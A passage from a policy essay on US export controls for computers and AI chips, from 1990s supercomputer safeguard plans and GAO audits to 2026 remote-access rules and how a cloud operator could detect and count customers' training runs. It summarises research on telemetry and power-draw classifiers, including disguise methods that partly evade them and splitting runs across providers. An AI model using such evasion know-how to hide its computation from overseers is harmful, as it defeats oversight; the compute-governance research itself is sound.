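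Besides relying on the operator's staff, the agency could require the exporter to station people at the site and require a quarterly audit by an independent consultant whom both governments had approved and the operator paid. US officials could inspect the site at least once a year on short notice and look through source code, inputs and outputs.

These conditions show that an export licence can regulate computations. They went much further than the 2024 sample conditions for data centers, which did not mention inspecting programs. They also varied by country. The agency sorted countries into four tiers and measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the third tier, which included India, China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, every buyer needed a licence for a machine above 7,000 MTOPS, while a German buyer could import the same machine without an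 individual licence, a safeguard plan or a quota.

One restriction still applied after the machine reached Germany. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use computers above 2,000 MTOPS that had come in under the agency's general licence, either in person or "computationally". Commercial users such as banks only had to stop them from programming the machine. An Iranian physicist living in Munich could have lost access to her university's new supercomputer. The agency was restricting access to computing power, as well as the movement of machines, three decades before the remote-access rule of November 2026.

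The old conditions also gave the US government more leverage over a buyer after delivery than the power to revoke VEU status does. The Bureau of Export Administration could require the exporter to do all the maintenance and keep few spare parts at the site. If the operator broke the safeguards, the agency could suspend the licence or block further parts.

### Objections to the safeguards

Reviewing a program is useful only if the reviewer can tell a permitted calculation from a forbidden one. *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington research group, describes this difficulty in the US approval of Cray computers for a network of Israeli users. A US official who had opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". Israel could use the computers to design aircraft, and even an expert would find the air-flow calculations almost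 impossible to distinguish from those for a missile.

That is a serious objection to any condition that depends on a computation's purpose, including the part 744 weapons bans in the 2024 data-center rule. It is a much weaker objection to a quota, because an aircraft program and a missile program that take the same number of operations use up the same share of the quota.

Another objection is that buyers will avoid a machine with so many conditions. Cray built a second computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but India abandoned the $10 million purchase in December 1992, after two years of dispute in Washington over how to prevent diversion. By then, Indian engineers had built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 ordinary processors. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, and that India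 could use its own machines in its nuclear program without restrictions.

Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, considered the lost sale a success. He argued that India's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. Later history gives him some support, because the substitute India found was probably not an equal one. In 1996, India's main nuclear research centre was planning to buy a Cray even though it had its own computers, which it would have had to modify for some high-speed jobs. A former Param engineer, who by then worked for Cray's parent company, said that the Indian machine had not given exact results on the weather centre's programs. The Param's developers disputed the comparison.

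The conditions could also disappear without anyone deciding that a site had become safe. In late 1995, the United States raised the computer speed above which civilian buyers in the third tier needed a licence. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a computer that officials had earlier refused to approve. After the change, the sale no longer required a security plan, and it went ahead although US personnel could not enter the site. The lapse clause in the 2024 data-center rule would have had a similar effect on any training limit in an approval letter.

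Where a plan was still necessary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later used a shorter standard text. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* required third-tier operators to keep two years of usage logs, inspect programs "as necessary" and remove any that broke the licence. It also barred users from running programs remotely without permission. The standard conditions no longer included the monthly quota or the quarterly audit. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate.

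### One check in China

In many cases after the 1996 reform, exporters decided for themselves whether a customer was civilian. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO warned that civilian and military users could be hard to tell apart in China.

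In 1997, several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licences. Congress responded by ordering the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a third-tier country. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for the first year:

| Country | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
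| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

The low figure for China was mostly due to limited access. China did not allow checks until June 1998, and it would not let inspectors see computers that had arrived earlier. Inspectors could not check another 82 machines under the new arrangement because the exporters had not obtained a Chinese government certificate, which the Commerce Department had not required.

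The department described all 104 completed checks as favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its licence or exemption. Inspectors asked whether the computer served its stated purpose and who could access it remotely. They also considered whether the site seemed too well guarded for an ordinary business. Such a check is good evidence that a machine is where it should be, but much weaker evidence about its use, because inspectors could not learn from a visit what had run the month before unless they also examined the logs and programs.

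The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it excludes sites that inspectors could not reach and cases they had not finished. GAO reports that in one unfinished case, inspectors found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. GAO did not report how often the safeguard plans had caught a forbidden computation, so detecting such computations, the hardest part of the old system, remains largely untested.

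### Factories in China after 2007

In June 2007, BIS created what it now calls the General VEU, and that October it approved the first five Chinese companies. The program limited where and how they could use their equipment. Their approval letters could also restrict the kinds of chips they made with it or require them to screen customers. The restriction on chips is activity-based because it concerns what the factory produces.

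GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) describes three types of checks that BIS planned. BIS would review each company every six months, using the company's own reports, public data and intelligence. Six months after the first shipment, it would begin a second series of reviews that added export records from the Census Bureau and from sellers. If either type of review raised concerns, the agencies could decide to inspect the site.

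Unlike the first two layers, the third needed China's cooperation. In October 2007, China's commerce ministry barred Chinese organizations from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. The companies had promised to admit US inspectors, but their own government could now stop them. BIS tried to use a 2004 inspection agreement as a stopgap. That agreement required a Chinese government statement for the shipments, although the VEU program was supposed to reduce paperwork.

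GAO found that the United States had not settled its own procedures either. Fifteen months after the program began, the agencies were still debating how to choose sites for inspection. The BIS officer in Beijing told GAO she knew of no procedures for the visits. GAO recommended that BIS suspend the program in China until it had an agreement and a procedure.

Few companies were using validated end-user authorizations. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved to receive chip-making equipment had received any under its authorization. About 94 percent of such exports to China since the first approvals had gone under ordinary licences. Some suppliers preferred to use a licence they already had rather than do the extra Chinese paperwork.

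The Wisconsin Project also objected to the choice of companies. The US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* recounts critics' allegations that two of the five had ties to the Chinese military and that another shared an address with a company under US sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not visited any of the five before approving them, because the reviewing agencies already knew them from earlier licences. In a statement that December, BIS (2008) replied that the companies had a "proven track record" of commercial use. It also said that it could inspect facilities in China and had recently done so under the existing framework.

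BIS's reply reasonably answered a charge of misuse but did not settle the question of ownership, because a company can use every machine properly for years and still have a military shareholder who might later ask it to use them differently. BIS also said that the lack of an agreement on VEU inspections posed no security risk, although it had earlier told the auditors that meaningful site visits would be critical to its long-term support for the program.

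China and the United States reached a classified agreement in January 2009, and Commerce officials then told GAO that inspections had begun. During the 2008 audit, Commerce had also stopped the auditors from publishing how many checks it had made in China, because it feared that violators would learn where it was looking. Outsiders therefore know that BIS gained access, but not how often it inspected or how much inspectors could see.

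At the end of 2025, BIS removed from the program three factories in China belonging to the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS presented the change as closing a loophole and did not accuse the companies of breaking their conditions. It then gave them annual approvals for the equipment their factories would need in 2026.

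The withdrawals are therefore poor evidence about whether the companies kept their promises, but they show a weakness in using the status as a reward. If a company can lose it without doing anything wrong, it has less reason to spend money on strict compliance. Annual approvals let BIS ask questions and limit quantities each year without reviewing every shipment. They might also suit a data center that expands every year, but they would make it harder for its operator to plan a building that takes several years to complete.

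### Renting chips and smuggling them

Chinese companies' use of AI chips abroad was lawful in many cases, though news reports often describe it as evasion. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought the chips. BIS's published view at the time was that renting out their computing power for civilian work was not an export.

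The legal position depends on who receives the chips and, since November 2026, on who uses their computing power. The table covers civilian work other than commercial recommender systems and omits the grace periods.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| An Indonesian company rents 2,300 Blackwell chips to a Chinese one | No licence for the rental | Licence needed |
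| A seller ships the same chips to the Chinese company's own site in Indonesia | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A dealer uses false papers to send the chips to China | Illegal | Illegal |

The Indonesian arrangement would now be more than seven times the limit of about 758 H100s. Each Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so its 2,300 Blackwell chips equal roughly 5,750 H100s.

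In October 2025, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth, using false paperwork to hide where the chips were going. Data-center conditions would not have applied, because the chips were not going to an approved data center. An accurate inventory at every legitimate site would still help investigators narrow down where missing chips could be.

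The largest recent affair involves Megaspeed, a Chinese company according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang of Megaspeed helped broker $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. US policymakers are also examining whether she has links to the Chinese government. These are suspicions, and Johnson does not report that any court or agency has found a violation.

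The reports about the purchases, even if correct, do not settle the main legal questions. If Megaspeed or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, sellers needed licences to ship advanced chips to it anywhere in the world. If it was independent of any Chinese parent and rented computing power to Chinese customers from a third country, the rentals could have been lawful before November 2026. If it sent chips to China without a licence, it broke the rules regardless of who owned it. An investigator would need ownership records to check for a Chinese headquarters or parent, customer contracts to check the rentals, and a count of the chips to check whether any had been sent to China.

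The July 2025 settlement with Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, shows that a seller can have the necessary information and still break the rules. One of Cadence's customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's legal team found signs of the connection and worked to end the relationship, but Miller & Chevalier report that the company then exported to another associated organization. Cadence admitted 61 violations.

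In June 2026, BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million for supplying Huawei without the necessary licences. BIS said that Bosch's small US export-control team had lacked the expertise to handle a new and complicated rule. The Justice Department chose not to pursue criminal charges, partly because Bosch had reported itself. A data-center operator that has to apply the 2026 remote-access rule could easily be in a similar position, with few specialists to interpret a new rule and a good reason to report violations early.

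### Enough inspectors for which job?

BIS has never had many people to send abroad. In fiscal year 1998, it usually sent teams of two agents to a country or group of countries for two or three weeks. These teams made five trips to check computers, and US embassy staff did other checks. The Commerce Department complained that this work took resources away from investigations and would become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. The auditors were not persuaded, because the department had no analysis to support the prediction and could not name any other check it had missed because of this work.

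BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2026 and began hiring agents and overseas officers. It has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team and add specialized engineers. These staff would have to police all controlled goods, not only AI chips.

Whether that is enough depends on how many sites they have to visit. BIS expected ten applicants for the Data Center VEU. If all ten had won approval with three sites each, visiting every site once a year would have required 30 checks, fewer than a third of the number the Commerce Department completed in the first year of the supercomputer mandate. The remote-access rule is much harder to check because it has no list of approved sites. BIS must first work out which foreign data centers have advanced chips and Chinese customers.

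The inspectors' job also depends on what they have to verify. Counting chips is the easiest part, because chips have serial numbers, suppliers' records provide a second source, and an inspector can examine a sample of the racks. The main weakness is that goods can move before anyone visits, as with the two computers that a distributor resold in the 1990s. Inspectors also have to account for the chips' later owners, because a data center may sell its old servers.

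An inspector visiting a data center can learn very little about who owns its customers. That evidence is in company registers, contracts and bank records, often in another country, and ownership can change whenever someone sells shares. The rules on which owners matter can also change for political reasons. In September 2025, BIS extended its controls to companies at least half-owned by organizations on certain US restricted lists. It suspended the extension less than two months later, during trade talks with China, which made part of the work of checking customers' shareholders unnecessary.

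Reviewing computations takes the most work, and the supercomputer safeguards required it on a much smaller scale. The New Delhi weather centre had one processor and a fairly stable set of programs. A cloud company may have thousands of chips and hundreds of customers, who rewrite their software every day and regard it as a trade secret. Few of them would let the operator's security staff certify each new version. Limiting the amount of computing would be less intrusive than reviewing its purpose, but the operator would have to add up a customer's use over months and perhaps across several sites.

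In August 2026, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the Export Administration Regulations still required a signed safeguard plan with any licence application for a high-performance computer bound for a third-tier country, and referred applicants to BIS's sample plan.

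## What an operator can know about a customer's training run

Saffron Cloud usually can't read a customer's program before it runs, as security staff at 1990s supercomputer sites could, because its customers pay it to stay out of their code and data. It still learns a good deal about them from billing, maintaining machines and checking for fraud. Whether a limit on training could work in its data centers depends on how much of a training run it can reconstruct from that information.

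### The view from the billing office

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) studied what companies that rent out computing power already know about their customers. They conducted six interviews with commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small providers.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
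|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
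| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers normally can't inspect it |

Saffron may find it easier to establish how much computing a customer bought than who owns the customer, because customers can fake much of what they tell it about themselves but can hardly disguise how many chips they rent. This favours activity-based conditions, at least where the activity is defined by quantity.

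Saffron also sees far more than an outsider could. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check compliance with international AI agreements, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that load but couldn't tell from it that the customer was doing AI work. The most distinctive traffic of a training run, in which the chips exchange updates to the model, stays on the data center's internal network, which Saffron runs.

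Saffron can't see what a model is for or what it will be able to do. A model that answers bank customers in Arabic and a model that finds flaws in software could produce the same bill. Saffron also doesn't know whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, whether the weights had already been trained for months before they arrived, or what the customer is running at other data centers.

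### Turning a bill into a count of operations

Saffron can use the earlier formula for training compute to estimate how much training a customer could have done. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting". The table shows how long a customer would need to reach 10^26 operations on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. The smallest cluster in the table is the size at which the November 2026 remote-access rule starts to require a licence for Chinese companies.

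| H100 chips | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 758 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 16,000 | 183 days | 91 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 15 days |

Saffron gets the number of chips and the hours from its own invoices, but the 40 percent utilization is an assumption. Over 183 days, the customer with 16,000 chips would perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30 percent utilization, which is under the limit, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 percent, which is over it. Saffron could narrow the range by reading the performance counters that record chip activity, but only some providers collect that data now.

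The number format is a larger source of error, because it can halve the training time, as the table shows. If Saffron wrongly assumes 16-bit numbers, it will record 5 × 10^25 operations for a run that took 10^26, and the invoice will be the same in either case. A rule could require operators to assume the fastest format the chip supports unless the customer shows otherwise. It could also weight each operation by its bit length, as BIS does when it calculates TPP, but then the same model would have a lower count if its developer trained it with shorter numbers.

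Even a perfect count of a customer's chips gives the operator only an upper limit on the number used in any one run. Traffic between machines can narrow the estimate, because chips that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job, and groups of chips with no connection between them are probably working on different ones.

Power measurements are a poor substitute for these records. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work an inspector could rule out from the power draw of Nvidia's A100 chips. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In the worst case, the inspector could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's maximum output in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden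 work might use a faster format than the declared work. It fell to about 6 percent under the most favourable conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work and compare. Power measurements are therefore much more useful to an inspector who already has a truthful account of most of the work.

### Telling training from inference

In training, unlike inference, the chips calculate how each parameter should change and then update the parameters. In a large run, all the chips stop to exchange results at the end of each step, so power use rises and falls in a regular cycle, often about once a second. Demand for inference is more irregular because users send requests whenever they like.

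Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to involve tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant use, regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside world. They suggested that providers record known jobs on their own hardware, build a classifier from those records, and use it to check what customers say they are doing. Earlier classifiers had reached about 95 percent accuracy on the different task of telling types of AI model apart. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5 percent error rate could be far too high for a company that has to report its customers to a regulator.

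*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) came closer to what Saffron would need. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine routine readings, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. The jobs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to code, data or model weights. It misclassified about 3 percent of the other work as training.

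They also tried to disguise training as something else, using 20 families of methods. The classifier was right about 95 percent of the time on average against a family that was new to it, but it did much worse against some disguises by people who had studied an earlier version. These results depend on trustworthy readings. Saffron can probably trust the readings when it controls the software that manages the machines, but it has less reason to if it gives a customer full control.

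Even a 3 percent error rate produces many false alarms when a cloud company handles many jobs. If Saffron has 1,000 inference jobs and ten training runs, the classifier would catch nearly all ten runs but would also flag about 30 inference jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. Saffron can avoid most of these false alarms by applying the classifier only to customers with thousands of chips. It may have five or six such customers, so it could telephone the ones it is unsure about.

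Nobody has shown that the method works on runs as large as those a 10^26-operation limit would cover. The largest machines in the experiment had eight chips. However, Rahman and Tajdari found training across several chips easier to detect than training on one, probably because the chips have to communicate. That gives some reason to expect good results on 16,000 chips.

### Checking the operator as well

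BIS has a harder problem than Saffron does, because Saffron controls the software that reads the chips and could send BIS invented readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) divides an outside inspector's work into confirming that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and ruling out undeclared uses. It proposes several independent checks, including devices outside the chips, staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

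In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings of the current, their classifier could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models they had not used to develop it. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. When they tested the classifier on each disguise after adapting it to the other three, it caught three of the four almost every time. It caught the remaining one 48 to 88 percent of the time, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98 percent.

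Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. The method records the current during declared work and raises an alarm when later readings differ, so it needs no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recordings that contained undeclared training and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The tests used one chip and a very small model.

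An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm went off almost continuously during ordinary non-AI work that was missing from the declaration. The system can also fail unnoticed if the original recordings are unreliable, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known examples of training. Saffron's customers change their software so often that inspectors would also have to keep recording new examples.

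A power meter for a whole building would be much less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the regular cycle of training in simulated power readings from a data center. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With the most effective disguise tested, 13 percent of runs went undetected for a day, but in small-scale tests that disguise required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. Large batches of inference can also have a regular cycle, which the method could mistake for training. The researchers had no measurements from a real data center, so it is not yet known how well their simulation matches one.

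(Some researchers start from even less. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied signs of chip use that remain when an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it.)

All these experiments classify the kind of work a chip is doing. To apply a limit of 10^26 operations, an inspector also has to add up the work of thousands of chips over weeks or months, and none of the classifiers does that. The count would still come mostly from the operator's records.

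### A January run in a July report

Even good records of how customers use chips can arrive too late to be of much use. Suppose Saffron has grown to 100,000 H100s, and a customer rents all of them on 1 January to train a model with 10^26 operations. The run ends on 30 January. Under the 2024 conditions, Saffron's report on its customers' chip use during that half-year would be due on 15 July, five and a half months after the run ended. By then, the customer could have completed six such runs in a row.

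A slower run can also end before officials hear about it. On 16,000 chips, a run that starts on 1 January ends on 2 July, before the 15 July report. If it starts on 1 April, it is a little over half finished when the report is due, and BIS has some time to react. Unless Saffron has to report the run early as a material change to its application, whether officials hear about it before it ends depends on its size and start date.

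More frequent reports would help up to a point. A monthly report could still arrive just after a 29-day run had ended. With weekly reports, BIS would learn of the run when it was about a quarter complete, leaving an official three weeks to read the report, ask questions and decide whether to intervene. BIS would need to know about the reservation to have any chance of stopping a run before it starts.

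### Earlier plans to enlist cloud companies

Researchers had proposed closer supervision than this before BIS created the Data Center VEU. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model in their memory. The developer would keep records proving which training run had produced each snapshot, and inspectors would check the snapshots against those records. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling. Inspectors would not have to rely on the cloud company's word, but the plan required new software inside the chips and a method that did not yet exist for proving how a model was trained.

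In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies be required, as banks are, to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. The requirement would apply to customers above a threshold of computing power, which the government would set with the industry's help and adjust as the technology changed.

In the same month, President Biden signed an executive order that adopted part of this approach. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and called for US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in early 2024, but the order was rescinded in January 2025. The duty on cloud companies was actor-based as well as activity-based, since they did not have to report an American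 customer for the same run, which American developers were supposed to report themselves.

Heim and colleagues argued in March 2024 that cloud companies' duties should also cover domestic developers, whose models could be dangerous too. They saw four jobs for cloud companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records, checking customers' statements and cutting off those who break the rules. They also pointed out a gap in the order. Officials would have learned through reporting that a foreign customer was training a model that someone might misuse later, but the order gave them no explicit power to make the cloud company stop the training.

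### What a workable rule would require

A condition on training could depend on the size of a customer's reservation. An H100 at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day with 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 1.5 million with 8-bit numbers. BIS could require notice before any customer receives more than 1.5 million H100-days, roughly 16,000 chips for 91 days or 100,000 chips for 15. Saffron could apply this rule by reading the contract, before the customer starts using the chips.

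Customers often extend their contracts, so Saffron would have to keep a running total of each customer's chip-days. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that a developer will want to finish a leading model within about 18 months, before competitors move ahead. If a rule counts the previous 18 months, a customer needs roughly 2,700 H100s for the whole period to reach 1.5 million chip-days. Saffron could ignore smaller customers, who probably make up nearly all of its customer base.

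This trigger would flag a lot of harmless work. A company that runs a chatbot on 16,000 chips for a year uses 5.8 million chip-days and may train nothing. It would have to declare that it was doing inference, and Saffron would compare the declaration with its own readings. A company planning a large training run would declare the expected number of operations, the number format and any earlier training of the same model. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold the chips until the customer shows it has notified the government. The provider could also slow or suspend a job while somebody investigates a discrepancy.

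A company that trains models in its own data center doesn't sign a rental contract, so the rule would have to treat an internal assignment of chips like a reservation. Otherwise a customer would have to give notice of a training run that the data center's operator could carry out itself without telling anyone.

### When one operator sees only part of the run

A developer could split its training between Saffron and another company, and neither operator would see a run above the limit. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the trick of dividing a large bank deposit into small ones that the bank does not have to report.

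In response, they propose pooled reporting. Each cloud company would report its large jobs to a central body, using a code in place of the customer's name, and the central body would add up the jobs with the same code. They think this is feasible because they expect fewer than ten companies to have enough chips for the largest runs. They worked through possible cases rather than testing a system with real cloud companies, and they accept that cooperation between countries would be the main difficulty. BIS could collect such reports from the operators it approves, but it would miss any part of a run that used chips outside its reach.

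Pooling also makes customer identity matter again. If a developer rents from Saffron through one subsidiary and from a competitor through another, the central body can combine the two rentals only if somebody has traced both subsidiaries to the same parent. That tracing is necessary even when a training limit applies to every nationality and nobody has to ask where the parent is from.

Training across distant sites raises a similar problem. Developers used to need all the chips in one place because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, whose developers trained it over the internet and synchronized the sites only every 38 minutes. Seferis and Fist note that early experiments with such methods were much smaller than the largest training runs. *Does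 Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) takes the possibility of distributed runs at that scale more seriously. An operator can prepare by adding up all of a customer's chips, wherever they are. The remote-access rule adds up chips only across linked sites, so a training rule would need a wider definition that includes unlinked ones.

### Ability gained after the main run

The number of operations in a training run is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it may be becoming less reliable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason through problems. The reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much computing as GPT-4o's original training, yet o1 did far better on difficult science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI estimates that using the same computing for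 more of the original kind of training would have achieved almost nothing.

A customer could therefore bring a finished model to Saffron and improve it greatly with a job well below any notice threshold. The classifiers may also be less reliable here, because much of the time in this kind of training goes to generating practice answers, which is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a dependable basis for regulation.

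In January 2025, BIS dealt with part of the problem by counting later training towards a model's total. That helps if the original run was large, but only the developer knows the full history. Saffron would have to ask for it and would have no records of its own to check the earlier part against. A lower threshold for further training would catch more cases but would also produce many more notices about routine work.

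### Customers' secrets and customers' declarations

Developers guard the details of their training closely, and a cloud company that passed them on would lose business. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no text or model weights, which makes them much easier to accept than the program inspections of the 1990s. They still carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier work that recovered a model's structure, and even a user's text, from physical or other indirect signals. An inspector with a very sensitive probe could learn more than the rule requires, so it would be safer to keep detailed readings in the data center and send BIS only totals and alarms.

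Some newer chips, including the H100, have a protected area that lets a customer prove selected facts about a job without revealing the rest. A customer might one day use it to prove how many operations a training run took. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial data centers.

For now, Saffron's best option is probably to compare what a developer declares with its bill. If the developer rented 16,000 H100s for 183 days and declares a model that took 10^26 operations to train, the two agree. If it declares a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the earlier rule of thumb gives only 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which leaves about 94 percent of the computing unexplained. The developer may have abandoned several runs, carried out experiments or used the chips to serve customers. Saffron can ask for the logs of that other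 work and check whether it accounts for the rest of the computing.

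## The argument for a training rule that binds every customer

No American export rule requires Saffron Cloud to collect such declarations from all its customers. Under the remote-access control of November 2026, Saffron does not have to ask what a customer is training once it has ruled out a Chinese parent. BIS could close this gap with a short condition in its licences and authorizations. The text below is an illustration, and no agency has proposed it.

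> Before anyone, including the operator and its affiliates, uses the authorized chips for training expected to take a model above 10^26 operations in total, the operator must notify BIS and hold the developer's written safety plan. The notice must give the developer's name, the start date, the number of chips and the expected number of operations. The plan must say how the developer will test whether the model can help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or evade human control. It must also say how the developer will protect the weights from theft and which test results would make it stop. The operator must keep the plan for five years and show it to BIS inspectors on request. These duties are the same whatever the nationality, location or headquarters of the developer and its parent.

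The five-year period and the duty to show records come from the January 2025 standards that CustomsMobile reprints. Unlike paragraph 7 of those standards, the clause requires only notice, so officials can't favour one country's developers by granting them permission. But if a plan alarms officials, they need another power to stop the training run.

The case for the clause depends on six premises:

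1. Some dangers of very large training runs do not depend on the developer's nationality.
2. BIS has the legal power to impose the clause.
3. Enough large runs take place where BIS can impose it.
4. Operators would accept it rather than give up American chips.
5. Host governments and customers would tolerate it.
6. A duty that applies only abroad can still treat developers equally.

### Does the developer's nationality matter?

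In September 2024, BIS published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to make American developers report their largest training runs. BIS wanted the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including helping non-state groups obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replicating. Someone who stole a model with these abilities could misuse it no matter who had trained it.

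A safety plan would do nothing to prevent military use by a rival state. But BIS could use the clause alongside its controls on Chinese customers, so supporters only have to show that some dangers are common to all developers.

The clause could be redundant for some developers, because friendly governments may already supervise their own companies. But developers covered by the European or Californian law could probably reuse much of their existing paperwork, so complying would take little extra work. The clause would add most for a developer whose government has no such law.

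A safety plan is also only a document, and a careless developer can copy one. Even a copied plan would give inspectors something definite to compare with what the developer did, which they don't have now.

### BIS's legal power

The GAO explains that the Export Control Reform Act authorizes the Commerce Department to maintain the Commerce Control List and to require licences for exporting, reexporting or transferring the items on it. An agency that can refuse a licence can usually also attach conditions to it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made customer screening a condition of licences for some chips bound for China.

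AI safety is less clearly among the purposes for which Congress granted this power. In the act's statement of policy, Congress listed weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, hostile military programs, deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure, and foreign policy, including human rights and democracy. Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks fit this list well, as does protecting model weights from theft. The part about evading human control fits less well, because a model escaping an honest developer's control is an accident, and the passage on infrastructure concerns deliberate acts. Biased hiring software and bad medical advice would be even harder to include, so the clause leaves them out.

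The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already used the act to justify a training limit. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* confirms that BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule under the act, and BIS called the rule's controls "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests." The export rules also ban helping with chemical and biological weapons, and that ban covers every country. It counters an objection opponents could raise, that the AI Diffusion Rule is a precedent only for limits on places the United States distrusts, since paragraph 7 let Japanese companies train in Dublin without permission.

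Another objection starts from BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. If renting out computing power is not an export, BIS arguably has no basis for regulating what a tenant computes. That would be a good argument against a free-standing rule for all cloud services, but it is much weaker against a condition on the chips, because training is a use of the chips and BIS regularly limits how buyers may use what it lets them import. The clause therefore covers only "the authorized chips". If Saffron also had Chinese chips in the building, BIS would have a much weaker claim to regulate what ran on them.

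Few operators could test these arguments in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the act from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency. An operator could still argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution. A clause limited to weapons, cyberattacks and theft would probably survive such a challenge. The words about human control are less likely to survive, but BIS could drop them and keep the rest.

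### Two proposals from 2024

The US government tried to collect similar information in 2024 through two proposals, neither of which relied on the Export Control Reform Act.

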